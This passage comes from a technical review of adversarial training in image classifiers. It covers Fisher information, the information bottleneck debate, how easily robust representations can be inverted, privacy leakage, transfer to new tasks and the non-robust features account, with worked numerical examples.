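Even where the determinant is positive, adversarial training doesn't necessarily reduce it. Terzi and colleagues treat a larger budget as a way to lower the determinant, but their result concerns the largest eigenvalue. If training changes a matrix's eigenvalues from 9 and 1 to 4 and 4, the largest eigenvalue falls by more than half and the trace falls from 10 to 8, but the determinant rises from 9 to 16. According to the formula, the representation has gained 0.29 nats of information (nats are the units used with natural logarithms).

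The formula also assumes that p(x|z), the distribution of images that could have produced a given representation, is concentrated around a single peak. Achille and colleagues state this condition in their main result, but Terzi and colleagues mention it only in an appendix. The assumption conflicts with the conclusion they want to draw, because the approximation is least reliable when the noise removes a lot of detail and many different images are compatible with the same noisy features.

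### The dispute over the information bottleneck

Inversion seemed paradoxical largely because of the information bottleneck theory, which holds that a good representation keeps what it needs to predict the label and discards the rest. In symbols, it maximises

I(z; y) − β I(z; x),

where β sets the price of keeping information about the image. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby argued that ordinary training does this by itself, with networks first fitting the labels and then compressing their representations.

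Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018. They found that compression depended on the activation function. It appeared with units that saturate, meaning their output levels off for large inputs, but generally not with rectified linear units. They also found no consistent link between compression and accuracy on new data.

One difficulty is that these studies binned the activations to avoid infinite mutual information. If a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimate is 2.30 nats with ten bins and 4.61 with a hundred. Saturation pushes many activations into the outermost bins, which lowers the estimate even if different images still produce different activations. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues added real noise to each layer and concluded that the apparent compression came from clustering, as the features of images in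 the same class moved closer together.

A representation can have infinite mutual information with its input and still not be invertible. For example, a feature that copies one pixel has infinite mutual information with the image, but it generally does not determine the other pixels. Successful inversion therefore does not show that a robust network has more mutual information with its input than a standard one.

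Achille and colleagues avoid the problem by moving the bottleneck from the features to the weights. Their objective limits how much information the weights hold about the training set, but allows the features of a new image to retain irrelevant details. This removes the conflict between inversion and the bottleneck theory but does not explain why robust networks are easier to invert.

### Precision and ease of search

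How precisely anyone could estimate an image from a noisy representation is a separate question from how easily a gradient search finds a match to a noiseless representation.

The Cramér–Rao bound limits how precisely the image can be estimated. The covariance of any unbiased estimate is at least F_z⁻¹, so the expected total squared error is at least tr F_z⁻¹. Engstrom and colleagues added no noise to the features. As the noise shrinks to zero, F_z grows without limit and its nonzero eigenvalues no longer restrict precision. In that case, the bound gives no information about how fast a search converges.

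For linear features h(x) = Jx, gradient descent on ½‖J(x′ − x)‖² with step size η multiplies the error along each singular vector of J by 1 − ηs² per step, where s is the singular value. A large singular value requires a small step size, which slows progress in all the other directions. The table compares two Jacobians, using η = 1/s² for the largest singular value. The Fisher information values are for Gaussian noise of variance 1.

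| | Singular values 100 and 1 | Singular values 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of F_z | 10,000 | 100 |
| Cramér–Rao bound on total squared error | 1.0001 | 1.01 |
| Steps to remove 99% of the slowest error | about 46,000 | about 460 |

Cutting the largest singular value tenfold reduces the largest Fisher eigenvalue a hundredfold and makes the search a hundred times faster. The attainable precision hardly changes, because the least sensitive direction limits it. A penalty on the largest eigenvalue can therefore make a representation less informative in the Fisher sense and easier to invert.

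Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a plausible explanation for them. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more regular around test images but not around random noise. Yet Engstrom and colleagues recovered the target even when they started from noise.

### Reconstruction without gradients

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, tested whether easier search was the whole explanation. For both a standard ResNet-152 and a robust one from Qin and colleagues, they trained a generator to produce a 64×64 image directly from the classifier's logits and a random vector, without using the classifier's gradients.

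The robust network's logits still gave better reconstructions. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 ImageNet pictures and judged the robust network's version closer to the original 76.5% of the time. Measured with another network's features, the average perceptual distance from the original was 0.314 for the robust network and 0.376 for the standard one. This is a small test of one pair of networks, but it suggests that easier gradients are not the only reason for the better reconstructions.

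Changing the generator's random vector while keeping the logits fixed altered an object's pose, size and position, and often produced a mirror image. Several distinct images therefore fit the same logits, whereas the log-determinant formula assumes a single peak.

Teterwak and colleagues also added Gaussian noise of variance 0.55 to every logit. This changed the content of the standard network's reconstructions much more than the robust network's. A difference in scale is unlikely to be the reason, since the average distance of an image's logits from their class mean was similar in the two networks (42.3 and 43.8). The robust network therefore kept its advantage under real noise, at least on the logits, which Terzi and colleagues' distinction between noisy and noiseless features does not explain.

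Robust representations can be inverted even though adversarial training penalises their Fisher information, because Fisher information measures how well a representation separates an image from its near neighbours, whereas a recognisable reconstruction depends on large differences between images. Suppose images have two independent Gaussian coordinates, a with a standard deviation of 10 and b with a standard deviation of 0.1. One network's only feature is a and another's is 5b, both with noise of variance 1.

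| | Feature a | Feature 5b |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of F_z | 1 | 25 |
| Mutual information with the image | 2.31 nats | 0.11 nats |
| Total squared error of the best reconstruction | 1.0 | 100.0 |

Feature a has 1/25 of the Fisher information but about 20 times the mutual information, and its reconstruction error is 100 times smaller. If adversarial training shifts a network's sensitivity from small, fragile details to large-scale variation, Fisher information falls and reconstruction improves. This resolves the apparent paradox without invoking weight noise.

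### Limits on reconstruction error

Privacy researchers use Fisher information to limit what an attacker can reconstruct. In *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023) consider a device that runs the first layers of a network and sends the features, with added Gaussian noise, to a server. The standard Cramér–Rao bound is not enough because it assumes unbiased estimates, and real attackers make biased ones. For example, an attacker who always guesses the average image has an error equal to the variance of the data, however little information the features carry.

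Maeng and colleagues therefore use the van Trees inequality, which includes what the attacker already knows. For any attack, the average squared error per pixel is at least

k / ( E[tr F_z] + tr S ),

where S is the average outer product of the gradient of log p(x). It is large when knowledge of the data already narrows down the image. On synthetic Gaussian data, an attack that used this knowledge broke the Cramér–Rao bound but not the new one. The new bound also held on CIFAR-10 when they smoothed the images with noise of standard deviation 0.25. At 0.01 it failed over part of the range, probably because their estimate of S was poor.

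Their training method also penalises tr(J_hᵀJ_h)/‖h‖², the network's sensitivity relative to the size of its features. This penalty does not fall when the features shrink, so it avoids the rescaling problem that affects raw measurements of F_z. Together with a compression layer and noise during training, the penalty kept a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 91.35% with the network split in the middle. Without these measures, adding enough noise to reach the same Fisher information reduced accuracy to 22.11%.

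The trace makes the bound loose. In the two-coordinate example, it puts the total squared error above 0.040 for feature a and 0.032 for feature 5b, when the true values are 1 and 100. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, replace it with

(1/k) tr( (E[F_z] + S)⁻¹ ),

which gives the exact values in this example. Without noise, both bounds fall to zero if the network responds to every direction for at least some images. Hwang and colleagues derive a separate bound for noiseless networks that discard the same directions for all images. It is higher when those directions are hard to guess from the data.

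The new bounds held against every attack tested, although they were often loose for deeper, trained networks. To tighten the noiseless bound, the paper also counts directions with very small eigenvalues as discarded, which weakens the bound's guarantee. These results show why the largest eigenvalue is a poor guide to invertibility. Reconstruction error comes mostly from directions the network barely responds to, while adversarial training penalises the directions the network responds to most.

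### Private training data

An attacker may instead want to reconstruct training data from the network. In a model inversion attack, they search for an image that the network strongly assigns to a chosen class, such as one person's face. With a standard network, the search usually ends at a meaningless pattern that strongly activates the class, much as Engstrom and colleagues' search ended at the wrong image. In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) found that three such attacks became feasible on CIFAR-10 networks after adversarial training.

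Later work on face recognition supports a link between robustness and leakage. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, examined three defences meant to make a network's features depend less on its training images. The networks' robust accuracy closely predicted how often an attack produced a face that a separate classifier could identify (R² = 0.95). Training that rewarded non-robust features cut this rate from 84% to 6.5%. The attack failed on networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels, so a large amount of stored information was not enough for reconstruction.

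Adversarially trained networks at first seemed to leak much less than their robustness predicted. In October 2026 Smith, Torp and Breuer, in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attributed much of this gap to weak attacks and to the classifier used to score the reconstructions. When they changed the attack's loss and raised its learning rate tenfold, measured leakage rose for nearly every ResNet-152 they tested. For one adversarially trained network, a standard classifier identified 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained classifier identified 90.1% of the same images. Neither classifier is a substitute for human judges, and the adversarially trained one may favour features that it shares with the attacked network.

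The relationship fitted on the original three defences explained 74% of the variation across a wider set of defences and training methods when tested with the stronger attacks and the robust classifier, compared with 32% under the standard evaluation. A failed attack was weak evidence of safety, as it was in early tests of adversarial robustness.

Robustness may still help against attackers who see only a network's predictions. *Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes making the prediction provably constant around each input, which would hide the small changes that such attackers use to guide their search. Smith and colleagues' attacker has the network's weights and gradients, so the two results do not conflict.

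The evidence is more mixed for membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether an image was in the training set. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that all six robust training methods tested increased this risk. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) proves for a simple model that adversarial training can raise or lower the risk, depending on the perturbation budget and the size of the training set. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) found that greater robustness did not always come with greater leakage. Membership attacks exploit differences between a network's behaviour on training images and on new ones, so they reveal more about overfitting than about how much of an image the network's representation preserves.

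## Transfer to new tasks and the rival account by features

If adversarial training removes information tied to the task a network originally learned, the remaining representation should work better for other tasks. Terzi and colleagues tested this by freezing a network's features and training a new linear head on another dataset. Accuracy on clean images and robustness to attack can both transfer to the new task, but when Nern and colleagues reused ImageNet features on CIFAR-10, they found that one can transfer without the other.

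### Why less information might help

The prediction rests on two arguments. The first is that if a search can reconstruct an image from a robust network's features (inversion), those features must contain details the source task did not need, and a new head might use them. But a long search can recover details that no linear head can use.

In the second argument, which is about the weights, Terzi and colleagues use another log-determinant formula to approximate how much information the weights hold about the training set. They argue that adversarial training reduces this information by lowering the weight Fisher information, so the network should depend less on the particular images it learned from. However, this quantity describes small changes to the training set, and a new task may bring entirely different images. A network can also minimize it by ignoring its training data, but such a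 network transfers badly. The theory therefore suggests that robust features may transfer better but does not establish it.

### Linear heads on frozen features

Terzi and colleagues compared standard and robust ResNet-50 networks, using L2 training budgets of 1 on CIFAR and 3 on ImageNet. They retrained only the linear head and the batch normalisation just before it. The table gives clean accuracy on some of the new tasks.

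| Source | New task | Robust | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 58.3% | 36.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.5% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 70.6% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 84.7% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 76.9% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet | Birds | 35.9% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet | Dogs | 66.3% | 88.4% |

They explain the pattern by the distance between datasets, which they measure with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. The robust network's advantage tended to grow with this distance. The standard network did better on tasks close to the source, such as Dogs, whose pictures come from ImageNet. It also did better, 84% to 80%, when the source was CIFAR-10 and the new images were ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes.

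Distance cannot be the whole explanation. The robust network transfers better from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 but worse in the opposite direction, although the earth mover's distance between two fixed distributions is the same in both directions. In the ImageNet experiments, distance also coincides with resolution. The robust network did better on all five datasets of small images (28 or 32 pixels wide) and worse on all six datasets of larger photographs.

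Most of the robust network's advantage disappears when more of the network can adapt. In transfer from CIFAR-100 to SVHN, retraining the batch normalisation throughout the network while keeping the convolution filters frozen brought the scores to 91.3% for the robust network and 91.1% for the standard one. Retraining all the weights brought them to 96.63% and 96.60%. The standard network's frozen filters could therefore already support accurate recognition of house numbers, and its original score of 55.6% was low more because a linear head could not easily use its features than because information was missing.

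The standard network's advantage lasted longer on Birds, where its accuracy was 64.3% against 51.5% after full retraining. But its accuracy had dropped from 53.6% to 24.0% when only the head and batch normalisation were retrained, which suggests that the training settings were poorly suited to this small dataset.

### The choice of training budget

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They trained ImageNet networks with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and chose the best budget and architecture for each of 12 new tasks. With frozen features, the robust networks matched or beat the standard ones on every task. They also did so when the whole network was retrained, although most of the differences were then small.

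Their results for one architecture, ResNet-50, show why the two studies seem to disagree. The last two columns come from a further test in which they shrank every image to 32×32 pixels and then enlarged it.

| New task | Standard | Robust, ε = 3 | Robust, best ε | Shrunk, standard | Shrunk, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% (3) | 79.6% | 94.8% |
| Birdsnap | 48.4% | 37.1% | 49.2% (0.1) | 13.9% | 23.0% |
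| Cars | 44.5% | 40.3% | 47.3% (0.5) | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Pets | 90.9% | 82.5% | 91.3% (0.03) | 54.0% | 69.4% |

At ε = 3, the budget that Terzi and colleagues used, the robust network again does better than the standard network on CIFAR-10 and worse on birds and cars. With a much smaller budget, it does slightly better on all of these tasks. Most of the disagreement therefore arises because one set of results uses a fixed budget and the other uses the best of several.

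The small gains call for some caution. In the widest network that Salman and colleagues tested, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.8% to 89.9% with a perturbation budget of only 0.01 in training. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, a perturbation of that size changes each value by less than a hundredth of one brightness level. Such a large effect from so small a change suggests that the standard and robust networks also differed in some other way, and this architecture supplies several of the best robust results. The large gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are more convincing because they appear in every architecture and mostly grow with the budget up to 3.

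Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on how fine the differences between classes are. Suppose the class depends only on whether one pixel is brighter by δ. A network trained to ignore every change up to ε cannot reliably separate the classes if δ is smaller than ε. Telling bird species apart may likewise require details that a large budget suppresses. Shrinking the images removes such details, and on the shrunken images the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 beat the standard one on all 12 tasks.

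This could also explain the ImageNet results of Terzi and colleagues, where every win came on small images that had been enlarged. It does not explain the transfer from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, because the images in those two datasets are the same size.

### Small samples, shape and texture

The advantage of robust features is largest when the new task has few training images. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, fine-tuned ImageNet networks on 100 to 25,600 images from six datasets. The images were all small, so they enlarged them. They froze the early layers and retrained up to nine blocks of later ones. The robust network learned faster and ended with higher accuracy, especially on SVHN and on handwritten Japanese characters, the datasets least like ImageNet.

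Utrera and colleagues link this to a bias toward shape over texture. They tested the networks on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures keep the original shapes but have the textures of paintings. Accuracy was 20.1% for the robust network and 11.4% for the standard one. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 64.2% and 36.1%. The robust network also transferred better to photographs with the highest frequencies removed, reaching 85.3% accuracy against the standard network's 80.7%.

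A preference for shape does not seem to be enough on its own to explain why adversarially trained networks transfer better. Salman and colleagues compared them with networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, which directly discourages reliance on texture. The adversarially trained networks transferred better on every dataset in the comparison.

Utrera and colleagues also trained a source network with random noise under the same L2 limit. It transferred better than the standard network but less well than the adversarially trained ones. Training with a one-step attack worked almost as well as training with a 20-step attack. This ordering fits the sensitivity account, in which random noise penalises the worst direction only weakly. It also fits any account in which stronger attacks suppress more of the fragile features.

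### Whether robustness survives transfer

For robustness to transfer to a new task, it has to survive both the change of data and any retraining. Utrera and colleagues cite work by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, who found that networks lose more robustness the more of their layers ordinary fine-tuning changes. Even when the features are frozen, the argument that every linear head must inherit robustness fails without real noise.

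Among networks with similar features, vulnerability on the source task still helps predict vulnerability on new tasks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared supervised and self-supervised ResNets before and after giving them new linear heads, and found a strong correlation between their vulnerability on ImageNet and on the new tasks. For one self-supervised network, an attack tailored to each image cut accuracy by 54% on ImageNet and by 56% on the new tasks.

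The alternative is to train adversarially on the new task too. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested whether adversarial pretraining still helps in that case, using 40 pretrained networks and six datasets. The tests covered attacks in three norms and ordinary corruptions such as blur. Adversarially pretrained networks ranked in the top three places when only the head was trained, and again when the whole network was trained for five epochs. After 50 epochs, the best of them ranked ninth, and the top network was a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-22k. All the adversarially pretrained networks had learned from the smaller ImageNet-1k, so the comparison does not separate the effect of adversarial pretraining from that of data.

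Adversarial fine-tuning can also fail badly when it starts from a standard network. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned a vision transformer on aircraft photographs at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and it reached 6.4% clean accuracy and 2.8% robust accuracy. At this budget, networks took many epochs to start learning the harder tasks, which left little training time.

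Their remedy is to start with clean images and gradually raise the perturbation budget. This brought the transformer to 58.6% clean and 13.2% robust accuracy. A ConvNeXt from CLIP improved even more on photographs of cars, from 2.8% to 90.9% clean and from 1.6% to 74.1% robust. Ngnawé and colleagues thus show that a model can become robust on a new task without robust pretraining, which earlier researchers had called indispensable. However, the gradual schedule mainly helps clean accuracy. For the vision transformer on dog breeds, it raised clean accuracy by 14 points but lowered robust accuracy by four.

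Recent results also limit the claim that adversarially trained features are more general. Schlarmann and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered CLIP's clean accuracy on other datasets. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) uses one CLIP model to help make another robust. When the first model had already been adversarially fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, the second became more accurate on that dataset but far less accurate on several others.

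*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) also found that training on some types of ordinary corruption did not help with types the network had not seen.

Robustness can transfer fully if the new tasks closely resemble the training tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for simplified transformers that learn a new task from labelled examples in their input, without weight updates. With enough layers and clean examples, adversarially pretrained models approach the lowest possible error under attack on every task in a Gaussian family, including new ones. Standard pretraining cannot achieve this even with unlimited tasks and examples.

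### Predictive features that an attack can reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explain the effect of adversarial training differently. They argue that images contain many patterns that predict the class but can be reversed by a small alteration to the image. Ordinary training uses these patterns because they improve accuracy. Adversarial training stops the network from relying on them, so the network learns different features.

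For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is any function of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is E[y f(x)], and its usefulness under attack is

E[ min over allowed δ of y f(x + δ) ].

A feature is robust if it still predicts the class under attack, and useful but non-robust if it predicts the class only on clean images.

Suppose an image has two independent Gaussian coordinates. The first has class means of ±2 and a variance of 1, and the second has class means of ±0.3 and a variance of 0.01. After scaling, their usefulness is 0.89 and 0.95, so the second predicts the class slightly better. An attack of length 0.5 on each coordinate in turn reduces these values to 0.67 and −0.63, so the second coordinate now predicts the wrong class.

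Ilyas and colleagues support their account with two experiments on modified training sets. In the first, they replaced each training image with a new one, made by altering an unrelated image until a robust network represented it much like the original. Patterns that the robust network ignored therefore had little connection with the label. A new network trained normally on these images was accurate on the original test set and considerably robust. When they built the images from a standard network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

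The second experiment altered each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen class, then relabelled it with that class, so the labels looked wrong to people. Networks trained on these images were tested on unaltered images with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
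| Altered towards a class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog is labeled "cat", for instance, a dog's visible shape predicts the wrong answer on the test set. The network still scored far above the 10% expected by chance on CIFAR-10, so the small alterations must contain patterns that predict the correct class in ordinary images. With random target classes, some robust features may also have leaked into the alterations, although Gabriel Goh found that this could explain only a small amount of accuracy.

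The same account explains why one adversarial example often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples from which a network cannot learn anything useful about ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". Non-robust features can also do harm without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks outperform standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to these features. It also cites a 2023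 argument that non-robust features help only with supervised objectives. If that is right, losing them might do little harm to a representation used for other kinds of learning.

### Where the two accounts meet

A penalty on sensitivity can itself select features. Ilyas and colleagues prove how this happens for two Gaussian classes with means ±μ and covariance Σ. The ordinary classifier weights the coordinates by w = Σ⁻¹μ. Adversarial training under an L2 limit keeps the means but replaces Σ with

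Σ_r = ½Σ + I/λ + ( Σ/λ + ¼Σ² )^½,

where I is the identity matrix and λ depends on the budget. The extra terms matter most for coordinates with little variance, and these are the coordinates a small attack can reverse.

In the two-coordinate example, setting 1/λ = 0.1 changes the ordinary weights of 2 and 30 to 1.68 and 2.19. Clean accuracy falls from 99.98% to 99.1%, while accuracy under an L2 attack of length 0.5 rises from 29% to 94%. At a given level of confidence, the largest eigenvalue of the output Fisher matrix is proportional to ‖w‖², which falls from 904 to 7.6. The classifier becomes less sensitive by relying less on the non-robust feature, so both accounts describe the same change.

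*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes another reason for feature selection in small networks that store more features than they have dimensions. The stored features overlap, so an attack on a fragile feature also disturbs others. Dropping the fragile feature removes both the error from the attack on that feature and the error it causes in the others.

The feature account predicts that a network will learn from the apparently mislabelled images. Fisher information gives no reason to expect this, because it does not indicate whether a network's most sensitive directions carry information about the correct labels. However, the feature account is less precise about how robust a particular network will be, whereas a sensitivity measurement gives a number that researchers can compare with the results of an attack.

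The reduced-information argument predicts an advantage on distant tasks but does not explain why the best budget was 0.1 for birds and 3 for CIFAR-10. Under the feature account, robust networks should do well when the new task depends on patterns that survive the training attack, and badly when it needs finer ones. This fits the results on shrunken images. The explanation would be stronger if researchers first measured which features a new task needs and then predicted the best budget. Salman and colleagues had only image resolution as a rough substitute for that measurement.

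A sensitivity penalty also doesn't determine which of several equally insensitive features a network learns. Terzi and colleagues found that their robust CIFAR-10 network associated the colour green with frogs. A small change to an image can't easily remove a large green area, so the association can be robust even though it is a poor way to recognise a frog.

The penalty also does not explain why robust features look meaningful to people. Suppose someone shuffles the pixels of every image in the same random order and trains a fully connected network on the result. The architecture of such a network does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, so it can learn the same classifier with its input weights rearranged. The size of every perturbation, the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, the robust accuracy and the definitions of robust and non-robust features all stay the same, but pictures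 of the network's features look like noise. Whether features look meaningful must therefore also depend on the structure of natural images, the network's architecture and human vision.

There is evidence that robust networks' features are closer to the ones people use. Utrera and colleagues estimated which training image most influenced each prediction, and found that it belonged to the same class as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), maps of the pixels that influenced a robust classifier of medical scans followed the anatomy more closely than those for a standard classifier. The edge experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggests that this structure can contribute to robustness as well as result from it.

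The boundary between the two kinds of feature also depends on the observer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed the labels that computers would give to adversarial images. Their accuracy was well above chance for most of the images, so people can at least partly see some of the patterns that mislead networks.
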